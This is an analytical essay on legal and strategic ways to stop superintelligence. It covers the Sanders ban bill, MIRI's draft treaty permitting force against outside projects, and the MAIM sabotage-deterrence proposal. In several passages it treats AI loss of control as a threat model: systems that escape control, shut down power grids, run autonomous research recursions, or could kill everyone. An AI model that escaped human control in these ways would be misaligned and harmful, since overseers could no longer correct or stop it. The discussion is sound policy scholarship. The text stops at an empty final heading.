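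The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reported it was still in committee. It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats won control of the new Congress in November and the sponsors could reintroduce the bill then, but Trump could veto it.

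In March 2026, Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a safety law, and restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws protecting humanity from AI's existential risks. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, instead names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern. Judging countries by their laws is fairer than naming them, because the same rule would apply to allies and rivals, and a restricted government would know how to regain access to the chips. Somebody would still have to judge whether a foreign law was adequate, and China, which already regulates AI, would dispute an American verdict.

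If the United States had banned superintelligence at home, it could also offer China chips in return for a ban that inspectors could verify. This would give Beijing a reason to comply, which the present controls do not. But the offer would become less attractive each year as Chinese chips improved, and in 2026 Beijing was already leaving H200 chips in Hong Kong.

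## The draft superintelligence agreement that authorises force against outsiders

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would rely on diplomacy and export controls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a stronger international agreement, which would ban superintelligence worldwide and let any member attack a project that broke the ban, even in a country that had never joined. No government has adopted the draft, but any agreement that threatened outsiders with force would face most of the same legal and practical problems.

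### From a magazine article to a draft agreement

In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers and technology executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too little and argued for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop such training.

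Some readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he separates lawful from unlawful force. People who pay their taxes know that the state will not send armed police after them, so its force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A lone activist's attack is none of these, and Yudkowsky argues that it would also achieve nothing. If one AI company collapsed, its researchers would move to others and its rivals would buy the chips. He argues that only a ban that applied everywhere could work, and that states would enforce it with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

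Yudkowsky's argument against private violence should persuade even people who share his fears. But he uses "lawful" more loosely than a lawyer would. If a government announced that it would bomb any country that raised its tariffs, its force would be predictable and easy to avoid, but it would still break the UN Charter. Taxpayers are also subject to their legislature's authority, whereas a country outside a treaty has not accepted the authority of the treaty's members. Yudkowsky also says that the force must be "uniform and universal", but no coalition could meet that standard if it included nuclear powers that nobody dared to bomb.

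The draft appeared in 2025 as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website for the book he wrote with Nate Soares. The website says that its authors are not well versed in international law and that many of its numbers are guesses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published another version, with a longer commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

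### What the agreement would ban

Both versions prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations. By 2025, training the largest American models took more than 100 times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

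An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them would need five years to reach the banned level, while 20,000 would need about 35 hours. The limit on clusters therefore lets inspectors prevent banned training without watching every computer.

The training limit is low enough to cover systems that already exist. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. R1 has not endangered humanity, but they chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year, so after three years a cluster about 27 times smaller could do the same work. If that continued, the members would have to police ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore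 also restricts research into better training methods and chips.

### Article XII, clause by clause

*Article XII* contains the rules on force. It begins with the legal claim that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every member, that Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence, and that the speed of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". Most of the force it authorises would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, since the system would be unfinished.

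A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is conducting activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. That is a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence the Trail Smelter tribunal required for damage from fumes. Under the website's definitions, any unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, which lowers the standard further. An attacker could therefore act on evidence that an outsider was training a second R1, without showing that the project was likely to produce anything dangerous.

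The presumption spares governments an argument about a builder's intentions, and a fixed number is easier to obey than a general ban on danger. But 10^24 operations is a very low threshold for permitting an air raid, though it is a reasonable one for demanding an inspection.

The article treats force as a last resort, after other approaches such as trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. None of these steps is individually compulsory, and members may skip them all in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Any single member may decide to attack without the approval of the Security Council or the agreement's own Executive Council, though the Executive Council can recommend action.

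The draft permits what it calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, military strikes on AI hardware, and the physical disabling of facilities. All of these target equipment, and the article does not mention killing scientists, which Israel did in Iran. But it says Protective Actions "may include" these measures, so the list is not exhaustive.

The draft requires members to limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, since they forbid any attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The draft should state that the stricter rule applies, because a data centre used to train a dangerous system may also store hospital records.

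Members may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. The article also bans annexation and permanent occupation, but it sets no time limit on temporary occupation, which is a serious gap. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed Cyprus's constitutional order, and each reserved the right to act alone to restore it. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and Turkish troops are still there.

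The attacker must publish a statement when the attack begins, or as soon as security permits. It must explain the attack's purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, and set out the conditions on which the attack will end. The attack must stop when the agreement's officials certify that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. These requirements improve on recent practice. Trump gave several aims for the war on Iran in 2026, and Iran's government could not know which concessions would end it.

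Other members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to retaliate. Afterwards the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the Council can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker. These penalties would suit a member that had secretly trained a banned system, but they do little for people whose city a member bombed by mistake, because the draft does not mention compensation. Buchanan and Keohane's proposal that an attacker deposit assets in advance would provide money to compensate them.

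### Who would run it

The two versions differ mainly in how members would govern the agreement.

| | Website's draft | Scher and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Central body | An International Superintelligence Agency | A coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body |
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
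| Vote for a surprise inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Who certifies that the threat has ended | The agency | The coalition |
| Review of a Protective Action | The Council reviews it and reports to all members | The Council reviews it |
| Amendments | Any member may propose one, and any member can block it | The Council decides by consensus |

On the website's council, eight of the fifteen members could rule against an American or Chinese attack, and no state has a veto. Scher and colleagues' council has only two members, the United States and China, so a ruling against either would need that country's own vote. They defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power lies, and the two governments would be much more likely to accept it. But other countries would then depend on the United States and China to judge each other's wars, and each could approve the other's attacks in return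 for approval of its own.

### An outsider with 20,000 chips

Suppose the builder in the desert refuses to join and has 20,000 H100s, which it bought before the agreement took effect. Members have stopped selling it chips, as the draft requires. It has offered to publish its safety tests but will not admit inspectors from a body it does not belong to. Satellite pictures then show the halls drawing full power.

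Running at full power does not show what the chips are doing, because serving customers also uses a lot of power. But suppose an engineer in the project leaks plans for a banned run that could pass the limit in 35 hours. A member accused of breaking the agreement has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, while an outsider has no right to a hearing. Any member, including a hostile neighbour of the builder, could call this a time-sensitive situation, skip the sanctions and bomb the data halls that night without consulting anyone.

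However, a run can pass the limit without producing a superintelligence. American companies have already exceeded 10^26 operations without disaster, and a run of that size would take the same cluster almost five months. That is enough time to interview the engineer and seek a vote in the Security Council, but it might not be enough for sanctions, since successful ones have taken years on average. A better draft would let members demand an inspection when a run passed 10^24 operations, but allow force only on much stronger evidence and after a vote of the Executive Council.

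The draft also gives the builder the option of joining. Member countries may own large clusters under supervision and can normally buy more chips, and Scher and colleagues would add security guarantees. US chip controls on China offer no such exchange.

### Whether building a superintelligence is an armed attack

The International Court of Justice reads "armed attack" in Article 51 narrowly. It did so in its Nicaragua judgment and again in 2003, when it ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. The United States blamed Iran for mines and a missile that had struck ships, but the Court wanted proof that Iran had aimed at American vessels in particular. The desert builder is not aiming at anybody, so its project would probably not count as an armed attack under this reading.

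If a finished system escaped control and shut down power grids abroad, people would die as surely as from bombs, and many governments accept that a cyber operation with such effects can be an armed attack. The builder would reply that it had not ordered the attack, and lawyers would have to decide whether a state is responsible for a machine it can no longer command. The draft's supporters think that by then everyone would be about to die, so they need construction itself to count as the attack. Neither the Charter's wording nor the *Caroline* test supports that reading.

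States could together change that reading of Article 51. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can show how the parties to a treaty have agreed to interpret it. If nearly every government joined the superintelligence agreement and accepted its account of self-defence, that would be strong evidence of a new understanding of the article. This is the best legal argument for the draft, but it depends on almost universal support, because a small coalition can't change what the Charter means for the countries it wants to attack.

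### What a treaty can do to states that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-member without its consent, so a non-member cannot violate the draft's limits on training. Yet Article XII permits force against a non-member for acting "in violation of" them. At the least, the clause would have to describe the non-member's conduct instead of calling that conduct a violation.

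A treaty can still put outsiders at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required its members to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. That gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every UN member did. Members of a superintelligence agreement could also refuse to sell chips to outsiders, unless another treaty obliged them to trade. But they could not authorise force in the same way, because states may not bomb each other at will, and acting as a group does not give them that right.

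Article 53 of the Vienna Convention is a greater danger to the draft. It makes a treaty void if the treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, when states conclude it. If Article XII permits aggression, the whole agreement is void, including the inspections and limits on training, because Article 44 of the Convention does not let states remove the offending clause and keep the rest.

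A defender could read Article XII as permitting only force that is already lawful self-defence. A court might well prefer that reading, since it would save the agreement. On that reading, however, the article adds nothing to a member's rights against an outsider, and a strike on an unfinished data centre remains unlawful. According to the website, governments would probably spread its contents over several treaties. A good reason to do so is that a court could strike down the clause on force, if it were in a separate treaty, without ending the inspections.

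Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member state's Charter obligations prevail over those in any other agreement. States could promise one another not to call a strike aggression, but that promise would not release them from the Charter's ban on force or from a Security Council order to stop. It also would not bind the country under attack, which could defend itself and ask its allies for help.

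Threatening states with force to make them join could also invalidate their membership. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state concluded because of an unlawful threat or use of force. A government that joined only to avoid an air raid could later argue that it had never validly consented.

Under the draft, a state that leaves the agreement would remain exposed to force if it works towards superintelligence, much like a state that never joined. It must give a year's notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it refused, members could take countermeasures, since it would still be breaking a promise. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the Charter, which North Korea had not left, so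 the example supports acting through the Council rather than under Article XII.

The paper's other precedents include American and British air strikes on Iraq in 1998, the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges around 2010 and the strikes on Iran of June 2025. These show that powerful states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but they are poor evidence that the law allows it, because many governments or lawyers rejected the legal case for the air strikes and nobody officially admitted the cyberattack.

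### The survival of a state

A government that feared extinction might appeal to the International Court of Justice's July 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges found that using such weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but left open the case of a state defending its survival. They split seven to seven on that passage, and the president's casting vote carried it.

The Court's passage on survival concerns which weapons a state may use once it has a right of self-defence, not whether it has that right. So even if survival might excuse using a nuclear weapon in self-defence, it does not excuse a state without that right for firing a conventional missile at an empty computing hall. The Court held unanimously that a nuclear threat or attack is unlawful if it fails to meet the requirements of Article 51. The opinion may even be more useful to the target than to the members. If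 members bombed a nuclear-armed builder and seemed ready to destroy its government, the builder could claim that its own survival was at stake.

The judges also said that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. Supporters of the draft hope that open threats would make air raids unnecessary. If the raids would be unlawful, the threats would break the Charter too, even if they worked.

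### When the builder is a company

Article XII covers any "other actor" as well as states, because a private company may be building the system. Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine say that a state attacked by an armed group in another country may strike the group there, without the host's consent, if the host is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States relied on this claim when it began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014. Iraq had asked for help against attacks from across the border, and Washington argued that Syria's government could not or would not prevent them.

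Several Western governments and Turkey have made similar claims, while others, including Mexico and Brazil, have objected. The Court has never endorsed the doctrine. In 2005, in a case between Congo and Uganda, it declined to decide when a state may defend itself against large attacks by irregular forces.

Even the doctrine's supporters apply it only after a group has attacked or when an attack is imminent. The doctrine concerns where a victim may respond, and it does not make a company's research an armed attack. It therefore fails to justify force against an AI company, for the same reason that Etzioni's argument about terrorists did.

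The doctrine still suggests a useful order of steps. If the host government merely lacks the means to control the company, other states can offer money, engineers or police. The government may also consent to a raid, which would then not need to be justified as self-defence. If the host is strong and supports the project, the company's private ownership makes little difference, and other states are again in a dispute with the government.

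### What Security Council authorisation would change

The Security Council could remove most of these legal problems by finding a threat to the peace and authorising force under Article 42. Its decisions bind all UN members, so they would bind the builder even though it had stayed out of the superintelligence agreement. A Council order to cut off trade would also prevail over trade treaties. The Council could require inspections first, as it did in Iraq.

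The UN Security Council can also make rules in advance. In Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, it ordered every state to pass laws against helping terrorists and other private actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The order bound even countries that had not joined the treaties on those weapons. Some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for everyone else. A similar resolution could require every country to prohibit private work on superintelligence, and it would take effect far sooner than a treaty that each parliament had to approve.

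The Security Council veto would be less of an obstacle here than in most disputes. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would lead the coalition, so two of the five permanent members would already want the outsider to stop. Those two would still have to persuade or bargain with Russia, France and Britain. Since the coalition could probably win a Council vote, it is hard to see why the draft lets each member attack without one. The Council can meet within hours and could agree beforehand on the evidence that would justify force, so the need for speed does not seem a sufficient reason.

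A strike could be unwise or disproportionate even if the Council authorised it, and the United States and China could each veto authorisation of a strike against themselves. If either broke the agreement, Article XII would still permit other members to attack it, which could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Whether open threats make force unnecessary

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, argues that no government would build a superintelligence if it understood that the system would kill its own leaders and their children. A government might take the risk if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of death. In that case, the page says, the great powers should make it plain that they would treat the project as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who disagreed about the danger would then hesitate to defy them. The page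 accepts that force may be necessary if deterrence fails, and that war could follow.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that an agreement would need air strikes to enforce it. They argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would endanger both, through war, loss of control, or a seizure of power by whoever controlled the system. Each country would therefore rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example, each gains 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 2 and the other gets nothing.

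Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Inspectors could give each side that much confidence without catching every violation. The result changes if a government expects more from racing alone. The last two values in the table are invented.

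| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed before a government holds back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

Shared fear can enforce the agreement among governments that feel it. It is harder to stop a government that puts the value of building at 12 because it expects to control the system and grow rich. Better inspections won't change its mind, since it would build even if it were certain that everyone else had stopped, but a threat might. If a strike would leave it with nothing, it would give up once it thought the chance of a strike was above one in six, because 12 × 5/6 = 10.

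One in six seems easy to achieve, but a government that thinks superintelligence is safe may also doubt that others would start a war over it. Such a government could hide its chips, put them under a mountain or seek a nuclear-armed protector. Years of American and Israeli threats did not persuade Iran to close its mountain plant at Fordow.

Yudkowsky wants members to state their threats in the plainest words, so that other governments don't misread them. He thinks that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook British diplomatic courtesy for weakness, and that Saddam Hussein misread American signals before he invaded Kuwait. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, disagree. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris said that "certain things don't have to be said". A public threat is more credible because it is harder to withdraw,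 but it also makes backing down humiliating for the other government. Members could reduce that humiliation by warning the government privately, as long as its leaders understood the threat.

Yudkowsky's test case is North Korea. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have other states warn it and then destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would reply with a nuclear weapon, because that would end badly for its rulers, and he would accept the risk that it might. Katzke and Futerman point to a danger in this reasoning. An attacker may choose conventional or cyber weapons because it expects the conflict to stay limited, and that expectation makes an attack more likely.

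Suppose the data centre had a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction and a strike would halve that chance. Under the condition worked out for preventive war, the strike would be justified only if it had less than a 2.5 per cent chance of causing a comparable catastrophe. The risk from the strike would depend more on China's position than on the type of missile, because China has a defence treaty with North Korea. If China had joined the agreement, Article XII would reduce this risk, because China would have promised not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. Russia also has a defence treaty with North Korea and would need to make the same promise.

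### The missing agreement between Washington and Beijing

The threat to outsiders therefore depends on an agreement between the United States and China that does not exist. The Harris brothers interviewed arms-control negotiators and reported that a treaty will not happen on the present course. They told Shapira that it would need two-thirds of the votes in the US Senate, and that nobody can yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. They expect negotiations only after an AI disaster that kills many people, and before then they want the United States to prepare ways to enforce a deal.

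A president can avoid needing Senate approval by making a non-binding political commitment, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. But Donald Trump abandoned that deal three years later. China would have good reason to doubt a promise that the next president could cancel, especially if it had surrendered its chips in return.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law, and they compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. The Soviet Union is a stronger example. It ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. But that convention had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had them, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is therefore strongest against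 an agreement that relies on trust. The draft instead provides for inspectors at declared clusters, and Scher and colleagues would let each power check the other with its own intelligence services.

China also fears a trick. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that China sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). When American officials raised the loss of control of AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the newspaper reports, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but this required neither to give up much.

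The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) reported that senior American officials doubted, before Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The American and Chinese governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, neither of which includes inspections or a means of enforcement. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) discusses such measures as a way to build confidence.

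Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement is missing, and they propose reaching the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The September channel could be a start. But waiting for a disaster to create the will, as the Harrises expect, is a poor plan if Yudkowsky is right, because the first disaster might leave nobody alive to negotiate.

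## Threats to sabotage a great power's superintelligence project

The companies closest to building a superintelligence are American and Chinese. Both governments could veto any Security Council action against themselves, and both have nuclear weapons, so no other country could safely bomb their data centres. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. An attack on China has become far more dangerous since then.

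In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the two powers can still restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

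### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues consider an American government project to build a superintelligence before China does, and they think China would see two dangers in it. The Americans could lose control of the system, which could then kill everyone, including people in China, or they could keep control and use it to invent weapons that made China's nuclear deterrent useless. Either danger would give China reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese one. If both governments understood this, neither would expect to finish such a project, so neither would try.

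A government can escalate its threat in steps. It first spies on its rival's project, then secretly interferes with the work, then launches cyberattacks that the rival is bound to notice, and then strikes data centres or their power plants. It could go further by threatening targets unrelated to AI, and the conflict could become a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. The steps are meant to give the rival several chances to back down before anybody is killed.

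MAIM works only while each side's data centres remain vulnerable. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long, by the same estimate, and hackers or disloyal employees could still reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities, tell each other what would provoke sabotage, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves customers. They see the standoff as temporary, until states have better ways to verify what others are building.

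Proponents of threatening sabotage prefer it to a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, and because they expect governments to cheat on a treaty that nobody can verify or enforce. They also reject an open race, because a government afraid of falling behind might accept a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control of its AI. That is over 30,000 times the three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton set as acceptable before the first atomic test in 1945.

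### Drawing a red line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, the institute that drafted the superintelligence agreement, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that would set off a response. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and other states must be able to explain beforehand where the line is and see when it is crossed.

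Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement, which he calls an intelligence recursion. MIRI objects that developers will approach this point gradually. If AI did a tenth of a company's research one year and a fifth the next, neither share would seem to justify risking war, and the same might be true of every later increase. A system trained to write ordinary software may also turn out to be good at AI research, and developers often extend a system's abilities after training. Developers cannot reliably predict these abilities themselves, so foreign spies are unlikely to do better.

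Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a government can see missiles coming and usually knows who fired them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would recognise a national blackout as a grave act, whereas outsiders would struggle to distinguish a company that is giving more of its research to machines from one that is simply doing well.

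Inspectors could see more than spies, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to admit them. MIRI finds this circular, because a government would need inspectors already in place to know when to carry out the threat. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which outsiders can observe more easily. But the world would then also give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

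### Whether anyone would believe the threat

The other side also has to believe the threat. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, since developers can return to an earlier saved version of their system. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In simulated races to superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other, and both have carried on more slowly. This is weak evidence, because the exercises were few and the players were not real governments, but it fits the way Iraq carried on after 1981.

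Fear of retaliation might also stop a government from sabotaging a rival's project. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war, and so not carry out the sabotage that was meant to deter the United States.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its programme. A state that defies it and suffers successful sabotage also loses its programme, so it has little reason to give in. Suppose a government would gain *G* from a superintelligence, would lose an investment *K* if sabotage stopped the project, and would then suffer an additional punishment *P*. If sabotage succeeds with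 probability *s*, racing is worth (1 − *s*) × *G* − *s* × (*K* + *P*) on average. Stopping is worth nothing, so the government should stop only if

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *K* + *P*).

The figures below are invented, and they assume that a state that succeeded would be too powerful to punish.

| Gain from success (*G*) | Investment lost (*K*) | Extra punishment (*P*) | How often sabotage must succeed |
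|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 67% |

In the first row, sabotage has to work almost every time. Adding a severe punishment lowers the required success rate to 50 per cent, but such a punishment would mean attacking much more than a data centre, which MIRI thinks makes uncontrolled escalation far more likely. In the last row, the government expects to gain less if its project succeeds, perhaps because it thinks the system might kill the country's leaders. Persuading a rival of that danger would therefore make a threat more effective without making it more violent.

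Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and its defiance would show others how determined it was. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to delay a rival, but sabotage could also make the rival more determined, as the raid on Osirak seems to have made Saddam.

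### Time to act, and a reason to stop

Deterrence also fails if the danger arrives before anybody can respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. David Abecassis, who helped to write the draft agreement, thinks it could take days or weeks. Even the slower estimate leaves rivals little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of AIs that make a decade's research progress in a year. At that speed, if a rival took six weeks to notice the recursion, check its evidence and make a decision, the project would meanwhile make about fourteen months' worth of ordinary progress. That is twice the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones since 2023. Cautious governments would want to act before the recursion began, but the evidence would be weaker then and they would be more likely to sabotage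 something harmless.

A rival must also believe that it will be safe if it stops. If American leaders expected China to continue in secret, or to sabotage their remaining data centres anyway, they would gain nothing by holding back. Sanctions fail for the same reason when a government doubts that they will be lifted if it complies. The attacks on Iran during negotiations have probably made this distrust worse.

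Secret sabotage can be hard to distinguish from ordinary failures, which are common in large training runs. A government that knows its rival is ready to interfere may retaliate against it for a software fault, or dismiss real sabotage as a fault and miss the warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the fear of disruption deters regardless of who would cause it. That may be true before an attack, but afterwards a government that cannot tell who attacked it does not know whose demands it would have to meet.

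### Who is the aggressor

Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the country seeking total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are only trying to keep some balance of power. They suggest that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and they expect opinion to shift towards their view as officials come to understand the stakes.

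They have a moral point. Lee's view that a state wrongs nobody by growing stronger is convincing when others can still resist it, but a state that could disarm every other country at will would end those countries' self-government as surely as an invader would, perhaps without firing a shot.

It is much harder to tell when a country is seeking that kind of power. An American company may only want to sell software, while its government hopes for military supremacy. Donald Trump repeated his slogan, "Whoever wins SI wins," on 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi Jinping, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general. A Chinese official could quote the remark as proof of a bid for dominance, though Trump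 also said that day that the two countries could work together on safeguards.

The law is less favourable to the defenders. Seeking a military advantage is not an armed attack under the Nicaragua judgment, so a threat to bomb an American or Chinese data centre would break the UN Charter for the same reasons as a threat under the draft agreement's Article XII. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme, but most of the sabotage they describe would be preventive. The plea of necessity would not help much either, because a country racing to build superintelligence itself has helped to create the danger.

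### Sovereignty in cyberspace

The law on hacking is less settled, because governments disagree about whether a cyber intrusion violates sovereignty if it causes no damage. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that he could find no specific rule against such intrusions beyond the ban on intervention. The Pentagon's chief lawyer took a similar view in 2020. France said in 2019 that a foreign state may violate French sovereignty if it penetrates French computer systems without permission. Germany said in 2021 that negligible effects were not enough to violate sovereignty. The African Union went furthest, saying in 2024 that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems in another is unlawful.

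A government may lawfully read the messages of a rival's engineers under the British view, but not under the African Union's. This disagreement matters for MAIM because a government that cannot send inspectors has to rely on spying to see whether its rival has crossed a red line.

Sabotaging a training run to make a government abandon its AI project would probably be unlawful even under the British view, which recognises no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. Unless a treaty says otherwise, each state is free to decide what AI to build, and breaking its equipment to override that decision is coercive. If the attack destroyed machinery, many lawyers would also call it a use of force, as many did after Stuxnet.

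The disagreement also affects how the victim may respond. It can answer an unlawful intrusion with countermeasures, such as disabling the servers behind it, but it can answer a lawful one only with retorsion, such as expelling diplomats. If American lawyers approved an intrusion as routine spying and China considered it an illegal attack, China might take countermeasures that it believed were lawful but that Washington saw as the first illegal act.

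### Sabotage for oneself and enforcement for everyone

MAIM has a clear advantage over schemes that depend on states acting for humanity, because governments already spy on their rivals and prepare to disrupt them, and they need no vote or treaty to start. Their interests also match everyone else's when the danger is a loss of control, which could kill the leaders of both countries. Wang, whose employer, Meta, is trying to build superintelligence, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

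The two kinds of coercion target different projects once each power trusts its own engineers. Suppose an American project and a Chinese project each carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and each government thinks only the other's is reckless. Each then has a reason to sabotage the other's project and continue its own, as the teams in the exercises did. Humanity might gain some time, but both dangerous projects would survive. If the two governments instead agreed to build one reckless system together and share the profits, neither would have a reason to sabotage it, but the rest of the world would still be in danger.

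A government that claimed to act for humanity would have to accept the same limits it imposed on its rival, as the draft superintelligence agreement requires of its members. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, but they also advise states to strengthen their own AI industries and use AI in their armed forces. A country could follow all their advice and still seek an advantage for itself. Its sabotage might sometimes protect humanity, but the country would be enforcing a rule that it did not follow itself.

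### Talks between Washington and Beijing

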